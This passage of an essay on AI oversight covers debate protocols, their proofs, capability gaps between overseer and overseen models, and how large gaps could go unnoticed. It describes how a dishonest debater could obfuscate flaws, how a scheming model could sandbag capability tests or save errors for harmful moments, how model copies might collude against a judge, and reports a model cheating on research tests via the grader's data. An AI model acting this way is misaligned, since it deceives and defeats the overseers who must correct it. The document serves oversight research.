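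This may be the hardest condition to meet with newer models. Some can already recognise the UK AI Security Institute's test scenarios when asked, and telling training from real use is a similar skill. A developer could make training and real use look as alike as possible, with the same instructions, formats and background information. But the developer would still be relying on the model to miss any remaining differences, and a more capable model is more likely to notice them.

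## What debate theory guarantees when one debater is much stronger

Experiments on oversight cover only the models and capability gaps that researchers test. Debate is one of the few oversight methods that researchers can also study mathematically. Theorists specify the rules, treat the debaters and the judge as computer programs with stated amounts of computing power, and prove who can win and how large a gap the rules tolerate.

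Papers on debate theory usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice claims an answer to a yes-or-no question and Bob disputes it. The judge has much less computing power than either of them, but can ask a person simple questions. The rules of the debate, called the protocol, should have two properties. Completeness means that if Alice's claim is true, she can win by arguing honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if her claim is false, Bob can win by arguing honestly, whatever Alice does.

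Some debate proofs allow the dishonest debater unlimited computing power, so the honest one can win even if it is far weaker. Others allow the dishonest debater only about as much power as the honest one has, so their guarantees hold only when the two are about equally strong.

If people's answers vary, the honest debater may win most debates but not all of them. The developer can then repeat the debate and go with the majority result. If the honest debater has a two-thirds chance of winning each debate, it wins a majority of 101 independent debates more than 99.9% of the time.

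Capability in these proofs means computing effort. A real model can also be stronger because it knows more or is more persuasive. Persuasion hardly matters in the proofs, because the judge follows fixed rules and the person's answers to simple questions are assumed to be correct.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with ordinary computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

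Suppose one debater, Alice, says a program will answer "yes" after a million steps. She states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half of the calculation has a mistake, and the other debater, Bob, says which half. Alice then states what the memory would contain in the middle of that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A program with 2^100 steps would need 100 rounds.

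The judge can therefore be far weaker than the debaters. But an honest Alice has to know what the memory would contain after 2^99 steps, which no real computer could work out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) see this as a serious limit on the original proposal. The proof also doesn't cover a gap between the debaters, because it assumes both can compute anything and are therefore equally strong.

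In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues also assume all-powerful debaters, and ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their debate, Alice writes out every step of the judge's own calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed value and the two values it depends on, which total about log₂(m) + 3 bits for a calculation with m steps.

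They conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, each of which reads one bit. That figure is the base-2 logarithm of a million, but their bound depends on the length of the judge's calculation, so a calculation of a trillion steps could need 43 queries. Either way the judge reads very few bits, which helps a developer whose judge is a busy person or a slow, weak model. They leave open whether so few queries are still enough when the debaters have limited computing power.

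### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 paper keeps the weak judge but limits the honest debater to a realistic amount of computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, that debater can still beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes T steps, the number of steps the honest debater needs grows roughly as T × log T. For a million steps the logarithm is about 20, so, ignoring constants, the honest debater needs about 20 times as many steps as solving the problem takes. This number doesn't increase if the opponent becomes stronger.

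Extra power doesn't help a dishonest Alice win, because she has to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. If her conclusion is false, at least one step must be false too. She can choose which step is false, but Bob can find it by checking each step in turn. The judge then asks a person about that step alone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but expert lawyers can't read every contract a model produces in training. With this protocol, a person would see only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. After training, the company would still run the debates, but with no person involved, and would accept Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

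The drawback of this protocol is that it requires a written argument. A model that has learned to recognise a good design, as an experienced engineer might, can't use the protocol until it can explain why the design is good. For a large program, the model would have to document how and why every piece works and answer every plausible criticism in advance.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the version for human judgements that vary. Even if a small change in those judgements changes the probability of the conclusion by no more than the same amount, the formula requires the judge to sample a disputed step about 20 million times. Theorists rarely try to keep such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

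The September paper is mainly about a different problem. Its main results assume near-parity because both debaters have the same sampling budget, although the underlying protocol doesn't need this. Holland and colleagues show that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a debate conveys to the judge. For example, a debater could correctly argue that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. Checking for a consistent bias over many steps can reduce this, but it gives the judge more work.

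### A flaw that nobody can find

In recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and the debaters argue about only one of them, which she may split again, so they don't have to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for code review. Bob says that a function returns the wrong value, Alice traces through the function, and Bob disputes one call to a software library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, and a person can look that up without understanding the program.

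This works if Bob can find the flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 1,000 subclaims, only one of which is false, and each takes hours of computing to check. If Bob has time to check ten, he finds the flaw 1% of the time. Alice can do this without knowing where the flaw is. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments", after it arose unintentionally in experiments.

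Suppose, for example, that a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time, and a widely used encryption system relies on this difficulty. Alice dishonestly claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains one. Both debaters know that she is wrong about at least one interval, but Bob would have to factor the number to say which.

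The judge can't simply believe Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

Near-parity doesn't solve this problem, because an honest debater who only matches a dishonest one will usually lose. In the example with 1,000 subclaims, Bob would find the flaw 10% of the time if he had ten times the computing power, and he would need 100 times the computing power to be sure of finding it. With the factoring problem, no realistic advantage would be enough.

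### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing what Bob has to do. Alice becomes the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob becomes the estimator, who says how likely its parts are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
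3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. He doesn't have to say which ones are false.
4. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the whole claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains the difference if she called the direction of his error correctly, and loses it if she didn't.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim to contest, and they repeat the process from step 2 with that subclaim.
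6. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person, the judge compares the person's answer with Bob's last probability, and Alice gains or loses accordingly.

The stakes rise with each round, so if Bob lies for several rounds and an honest Alice then catches him, she gains more than she has lost so far.

In the older recursive debate, Bob chose what to contest, so he had to find the flaw, whereas here Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities. In the example with 1,000 subclaims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know which one is false, she will almost certainly contest a true one, where Bob is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points, so she gains almost nothing. Bob has then correctly rejected her main claim without knowing which subclaim is false.

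But if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may secretly know which subclaim is false. She can then contest that one, where Bob's 99.9% estimate is almost completely wrong, and collect a large reward for a dishonest argument. Bob can prevent this only if he can work out roughly what Alice can. The proof makes this possible by letting him run Alice's program as often as he needs during his calculation.

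An honest prover can therefore beat an estimator no matter how much computing power the estimator has, but an honest estimator needs about as much computing effort as the prover, or somewhat more. If the new model is the prover and the two-year-old model is the estimator, the theorem gives the developer no protection. The developer could instead use a second copy of the new model as the estimator and give it more time to think, but the two copies might cooperate against the judge.

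How much more effort the honest estimator needs depends on the debate. The proof gives an upper limit that grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims in each split, n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds and η (eta) is the error the developer will accept. For two subclaims at a time, the part that depends on q is 128. For five it is about 164,000, and for ten it is about 11 billion. To reach 1,000 subclaims, then, Alice would have to split her claim in two, ten times over, rather than all at once.

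Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the extra effort as not too great. That is fair by the standards of complexity theory, where the alternative was a search nobody could finish, but a company might find even a factor of 128 expensive. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a real estimator might need much less. But a good estimator might be hard to find, because the proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step. Nobody can run that procedure, so ordinary training would have to produce an estimator as good as the one in the proof.

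### Stable and unstable arguments

Prover-estimator debate is useful only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε (epsilon) chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Arguments with a smaller ρ are more stable.

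Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If errors fall at random and each supporting study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one wrong study among those 50 would overturn it, and ρ is 50. If an argument needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000.

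Bob can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by casting a little doubt on many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. This limits the protocol's usefulness rather than its safety, because an honest estimator can still beat a false argument that is unstable. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step, to proof-checking software, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

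The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. An honest prover's average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while a prover that answers a fraction f of questions correctly averages at most f/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is the accepted error. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest prover averages at least 0.0039, and one that is right half the time averages at most about 0.0020 plus η. A developer could therefore tell from the prover's average score whether training had worked. But the developer wouldn't know which answers were wrong, and a scheming model might save its errors for the questions where they would do the most damage.

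The first version of this paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one subclaim is given the others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the mistake. The correction kept the general approach, but a company that had relied on the 2025 theorem would have relied on an invalid proof. A developer that bases a safety decision on a theorem should have other people check the proof, preferably with software. The 2023 paper's main theorem on varying human judgements was checked this way.

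### Picking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that handles the same stable arguments without needing the debaters to be nearly equal in strength. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

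Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support a result, and says that two-thirds do, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must fail to support it, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has at least a 25% chance of picking a false subclaim. Alice's extra computing power doesn't help her, because she has to commit to her answers before he picks.

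Each level of splitting multiplies Bob's chance of catching a lie by at least 1/ρ, so over d levels he catches it at least 1/ρ^d of the time. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he catches a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average, and about 290 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. If each claim splits into 99 parts, a person would have to answer 970,299 questions to check everything.

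Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. Arguing honestly is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to settle Alice's strategy before it can find Bob's. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train.

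An honest Alice must still be able to solve every subproblem that comes up and split the claim in a way that isn't too sensitive. This requirement applies to the stronger system, so a developer can meet it by using its best model as Alice.

In theory, the two-year-old model could then play Bob against the newest one, but somebody also has to confirm that the subclaims settle the main claim. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on this at the start and that a person can easily verify it. That is easy with published papers and a majority vote, but harder with a subtle program. The new model might propose a split that looks complete but leaves out the part containing the flaw, and the old model and a person might both miss the omission. A developer could test whether the old model would catch it by asking that model to tell complete splits from incomplete ones.

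Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better without a different kind of access to human judgement. If a checker can only ask a person questions and read the answers, it needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. In the example with 1,000 subclaims, ρ is 1,000 and there is one level, so ten questions give the checker at most a 1% advantage in telling a true claim from a false one. This matches Bob's chance of finding the flaw. With only this kind of access, no debate rules can remove the obfuscated arguments problem for unstable arguments.

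A July 2026 protocol by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi needs only one prover, so there is no gap between debaters. It works if the calculation can tolerate a few wrong human judgements, or if the judgements have a special mathematical structure. In either case, the parties have to fix the exact calculation in advance.

### Choosing between the protocols

| Protocol | Gap between debaters | Questions it can settle | Price |
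|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Not covered, as both have unlimited power | Anything in PSPACE | An honest debater may need an impossible amount of computing |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Any size, whichever debater is honest | Those with a full argument that people could check | The debaters write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Any size if the prover is honest, near-parity if the estimator is | Those with a stable argument whose parts the prover can solve | The guarantee holds only on average, and correct but unstable arguments fail |
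| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | Any size, whichever debater is honest | The same stable arguments | Many repeated debates, and correct but unstable arguments fail |

The newest protocol isn't the best for every job. The claim that a program contains no hidden flaw is about as unstable as a claim can be, because a single bad line makes it false. For code review, a developer could use doubly-efficient debate and have the new model do the extra work of justifying every line. Or the developer could set up a debate over a more stable claim, such as that the program behaves correctly on nearly all of a large set of tests. That would catch many ordinary bugs but probably miss a flaw designed to appear only in rare circumstances.

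### From proof to practice

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

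The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. Debaters that play this well nearly always give correct answers.
3. They stay this accurate in use, because the company keeps training them on debates about their work.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Debate theory is most useful for linking good play to correct answers. It also shows that good enough debaters exist, but not that training will produce them. A model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never rewards them. Ryd and colleagues found that reinforcement learning similarly failed on models that never tried the correct answers. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule out this behavior. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score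 then fell sharply, the debaters had been missing strong replies.

The proofs also assume that people answer correctly. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases won't, and debaters could learn to steer towards the questions that people get wrong. Training may need more answers than people can give, so in the sketch another model imitates the human judge. The company would have to trust that model not to misrepresent human judgement. Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that it is too weak to scheme, though they aren't sure this will work if the judge has to be very capable. A protocol that tolerates any gap between the debaters could therefore still depend on a weak trusted model as judge.

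Some knowledge doesn't fit the debate format because it can't be proved step by step. For example, a good researcher may be right that an experiment is worth running without being able to prove it this way. A false argument can also look sound if Alice uses the same word in different senses in different parts of it. A judge who sees only the final subclaim would miss this. Some protocols let Bob point out such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

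Whether the remaining errors matter depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before a reset and 0.1% of them, or about ten, are bad. The company is probably safe if successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes only one. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a scheming agent had chosen it to do as much harm as possible, so they limit their argument to settings where a few bad actions can't do much damage.

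They think the argument isn't strong with current techniques. In experiments, debate has mainly helped judges who lacked information that the debaters had. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which still had the faulty definition of stability when they wrote the sketch. The October protocol would remove the need for a Bob as strong as Alice, but it doesn't address models that hold back in training or people who answer wrongly.

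The sketch also assumes that the agent is only slightly superhuman. Buhl and colleagues use this assumption to argue that the agent can't manipulate its own training, and to support their claim that it can do little damage from inside the datacentre. A developer with a far more capable agent would need other evidence on both points, even if its debate protocol tolerated a capability gap of any size.

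## How large the gaps are, and whether a large one would be noticed

Whether an agent is only slightly ahead of its overseer depends mostly on which overseer the developer chooses. The table compares real pairs of models on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Each gap is the difference between the two models' scores, rounded to the nearest point.

| Overseen model | Possible overseer | Gap in ECI points |
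|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, two days older | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), which anyone can download | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), its predecessor | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | o1-preview (September 2024) | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38 |

Epoch AI scores Astra at 167 and Fable 5.1 at 165. Its recent scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the two-point gap may not be real. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a separate index, had the two models tied. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that OpenAI's newest model was 5.5 points ahead of the new Claude Fable 5.2 on a single test of professional work, which OpenAI chose to report. A developer that could use its closest rival's best model as an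 overseer would probably still have an overseer about as capable as its own best model. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta were further behind, trailing Claude Fable 5 by five to seven points in Epoch AI's data on 1 September.

The gap between closed and open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) matters to outside auditors and smaller companies, who may want an overseer they can run and inspect themselves. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in mid-July. A closed model had first passed that level in early March, so the lag was a little over four months. The lag was about one month for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and seven and a half months for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025.

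The overseer's age affects the gap most. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was about 15 points a year, with the faster trend starting in April 2024. At these rates, a one-year-old overseer would be about 15 points behind the best new model, and a two-year-old one about 30. OpenAI's models roughly fit this pattern, but the exact choice of model also matters. GPT-4o is five weeks older than o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason before answering, but it is 7 points further behind Astra.

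If 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch launched the index, a 15-point gap is three doublings and a 30-point gap is six. After six doublings, a two-year-old overseer model that can usually complete one-hour tasks would be reviewing a model that can usually complete 64-hour tasks.

A developer can also create a gap by choosing a small model. GPT-5.4 Nano came out 12 days after GPT-5.4 Pro and scored 12 points lower, a difference equal to about ten months of progress. A company that used its cheapest new model to monitor its best one could therefore face almost as large a gap as if it had used its best model from a year earlier.

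By these figures, the gap was about 6 points when Sol monitored Astra in OpenAI's tests, so the results provide little evidence about monitoring across gaps of 15 or 30 points.

### DeepMind's three conditions in 2026

The best ECI score has changed much as Shah and colleagues expected. Since September 2024, it has followed a nearly straight line, and Astra scored less than 2 points above that line.

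Progress on individual abilities has been much less steady. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 and Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same standard setup. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30% in July. The best ECI score rose by only about 8 points between March and September.

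Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, which include a simulated attack on a company's network, have also risen faster than their earlier trend. Such attacks have many steps, so, as with the ten-step problems, steady improvement on each step can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. The jump is just as dangerous to the company under attack when the underlying improvement is steady.

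DeepMind's first condition was that no model should go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The standard ARC-AGI-3 results don't violate this condition, since a score of 62.7% isn't reliable performance. Neither does the jump in robot control reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, where Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on a simulated two-armed robot and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. However, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could use memory-management features designed by OpenAI. March's best model might also have done better with similar help, but probably not that much better.

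The condition also compares each model with the one before it, but an overseer may be several releases old. A developer that still used its March model as an overseer in September would have had a model that failed nearly every game overseeing one that won most of them. So even if every release meets the condition, the gap between an old overseer and a new model can be as large as those the condition was meant to exclude.

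The second condition was that surprises should be rare enough for a developer to deal with each one. Between April and November 2026 there were at least three, in hacking, unfamiliar games and robot control. The most serious was in hacking, where Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself. Anthropic responded by limiting the model to selected partners working on cyber defence, which suggests that a developer can still handle a surprise of this size. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while it was developing the model. Anthropic judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but that the same rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. If surprises keep coming every two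 or three months, this condition is the most likely to fail.

The third condition was that surprises shouldn't be too general. The steady ECI is good evidence that most weren't. But Shah and colleagues expected a model with one surprising skill, such as finding software flaws, to lack the others it needed to do harm. Mythos Preview could both find flaws and exploit them. As general ability rises, models have more of the other skills they need, so even a narrow jump becomes more dangerous.

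### Was Mythos Preview a general jump?

Mythos Preview's general ability may also have been a surprise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) measures general ability with the company's own version of the ECI, which adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Anthropic split its best models' scores into an earlier and a later period, fitted a line to each, and compared the slopes. Progress in the later period was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as in the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic made the split.

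The highest figure is weak evidence. It comes from making the split at Claude Opus 4.6, only two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the later line depends on two models. Anthropic also gives Mythos Preview's score very wide error bars, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put the model on the existing trend of Epoch's public index.

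It is therefore unclear whether Mythos Preview broke the general trend. But Anthropic thought the step from Opus 4.6 was larger than the steps between its earlier releases, and it gave less weight than before to one of its safety arguments because the new model was less similar to its predecessors. The argument was that earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals, so a similar model probably wouldn't have them either. A developer can have this problem after one unusually large step between its own models, even if the industry's trend hasn't visibly broken.

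### How a large gap could go unnoticed

All these figures are reliable only if the tests measure both models properly. That is becoming less likely, because the best models now do too well on many tests. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months, a rate that both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have estimated. A developer could use these results to argue either that Sol was barely ahead of its predecessor or that it was more than a generation ahead.

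Anthropic has a similar problem with its tests of AI research skills. It used them to show that a model was too weak to speed up AI development much, but Mythos Preview and the models just before it scored too high for the tests to show this. Anthropic has stopped reporting the tests that have a maximum score because they don't distinguish recent models from one another.

The ECI is also becoming less precise at the top. Epoch's 90% interval is about 3 points wide for o3, from April 2025, and more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Part of the widening is unavoidable, because Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150 and scores further from that point are less certain. But if harder benchmarks don't appear, the uncertainty in a developer's measurements could be larger than the gap it wants to limit.

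Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to bring out everything a model can do, can be just as misleading. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up a small program of the kind that does the calculations in AI training:

| Model | Tools | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427 times |

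The new model is far ahead when both use standard tools, but the old model with better tools beats it. Anthropic also found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of words) when they could handle a million, and had to rerun Opus 4.6's tests.

Oversight depends on how capable each model is with the tools it is using. If researchers give the new model excellent tools for its work while the overseer reads transcripts with a basic prompt, the real gap may be much larger than the gap in the test results. Conversely, a developer that has spent two years learning to get the best from its old model may be able to close some of the gap.

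A model could also hide a gap by sandbagging. To sandbag only on capability tests, it would have to recognise them. In METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI investigators explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model with this skill could behave well on the alignment tests and do badly on the capability tests, and its developer might then conclude that it was safe and only a little stronger than its predecessor.

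This doesn't show that any model is doing so. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's ability to deceive wasn't good enough to invalidate the evidence about it, and training on a few verified answers can undo some kinds of sandbagging. But a smooth trend isn't reassuring, because a model that held back just enough to look like an ordinary improvement would also produce one.

Together, the errors described so far make a developer more likely to underestimate a gap than to overestimate it. Sandbagging and tests that are too easy both make the newer model look weaker than it is. Poor elicitation probably also affects the newer model more, because its developer has had less time to learn how to use it. Undetected cheating has the opposite effect. In Anthropic's research tests, Mythos Preview moved most of a calculation outside the part of the program that the test was timing, and in another task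 it trained a forecasting model on the grader's own test data. Anthropic caught and excluded these attempts, which would otherwise have made Mythos Preview look stronger than it was.

### Models that only the company uses

Outside users can't discover what a model can do while only its developer has access. An early version of Mythos Preview went into wide use inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company described the model publicly. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review beforehand, the first time it had done so before using a model internally. The review was a sensible precaution, but a few people testing a model for a day will find much less than millions of people using it for months.

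METR has since seen how far Anthropic's internal models can be ahead of its public ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined data on the company's AI research from August to October 2026, including three unreleased models. The newest, Model 4, finished training in September or October, but Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was a variant of the older Model 3. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the early version of Model 3 given to METR was better at AI research than the released version, although he thinks Models 3 and 4 are reasonably close in ability.

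Anthropic can see the gap because it knows about its own internal models, but regulators, customers and researchers can't. They may recommend an oversight method because it works between public models, and Anthropic may then use that method on an internal model that is several points further ahead.

### Would automated research widen the gaps?

METR's report, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the estimate was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

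This and Epoch's straight line seem to conflict because they measure different things. Epoch's line follows the best public model from any company, and Anthropic spent part of this period catching up. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. These are rough rates calculated from only three models. METR also counted the unreleased models, which Epoch couldn't. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier system card.

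If Anthropic's earlier rate was 13 points a year, METR's central estimate implies a rate of about 25, and the top of its range implies about 39. The table shows how far behind an overseer would be if the newest model kept improving at each rate. The table is not a forecast, and it treats Anthropic's private index as if it used the same scale as Epoch's.

| Yearly progress in ECI points | Two-month-old overseer | One-year-old overseer | Two-year-old overseer |
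|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (Epoch's trend) | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 25 (METR's central estimate) | 4 | 25 | 50 |
| 39 (top of METR's range) | 7 | 39 | 78 |

Faster progress therefore matters little to a developer that replaces its overseer every two months, but it matters a lot to one that can't find a newer model it trusts.

Whether this continues depends on what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although the company's own models made the ratings. If AI is doing more of the research each month, progress could speed up further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress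 over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

However, in April Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview's gains and concluded that they had made the key advances without much help from AI. When the company investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions, it also found that several were overstated. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

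Faster work by individual researchers also doesn't mean equally fast progress, because they still need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would require staff to be about 40 times as productive. By October, staff with the newest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is still far below 40 times, yet METR thinks progress has roughly doubled. Either the April calculation was too pessimistic or these surveys are a poor guide.

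METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff surveys, partly because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

METR's estimate also has limits. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so other researchers can't check the conclusion properly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts this in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is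 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the cause of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the work.

AI is probably widening the gap between Anthropic's newest models and its old ones, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. The effect on gaps between companies is less clear. Anthropic would pull ahead if only its own research sped up, but other companies also have models that can help with research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore stay close to each other while developers of open-weight models, who often have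 less computing power, fall further behind.

### What to measure

The most useful number would be the capability gap between the models a company uses together. Companies could report the age of each important overseer and how it compares with the model it watches, including models that the public can't use. They already know which models these are, so this would take much less work than a new research programme. Reports over a year or two would also show how long a company takes to approve a new model as an overseer, which probably matters more than the exact rate of progress.

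Companies should measure the capability gap between the newest model and each of its overseers, giving every model the tools it has in practice. They should also have the newest model hide flaws in real programs and test how many each overseer can find, because general capability scores only roughly predict this.

Measuring time horizons requires harder tasks, and METR or the developer should decide how to treat cheating before seeing the results. Otherwise, whoever reports the result can choose among figures as far apart as 11.3 and 270 hours. To check for sandbagging, a developer could train a copy of the new model on a few carefully verified answers and see whether its scores jump. A large jump would mean the original scores had understated the gap, either because the model was holding back or because the developer had failed to draw out its full ability.

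The effect of automated research will be harder to determine. METR has recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options, along with other kinds of evidence. A more direct test would give teams with and without the newest model similar research projects and the same computing power, then compare how much they improve a model after three months. This would be expensive, and the teams without the newest model would fall behind. But outside evaluators could publish the size of the effect without revealing the methods that Anthropic wants to keep secret.

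## Whether an overseer of similar ability can be trusted

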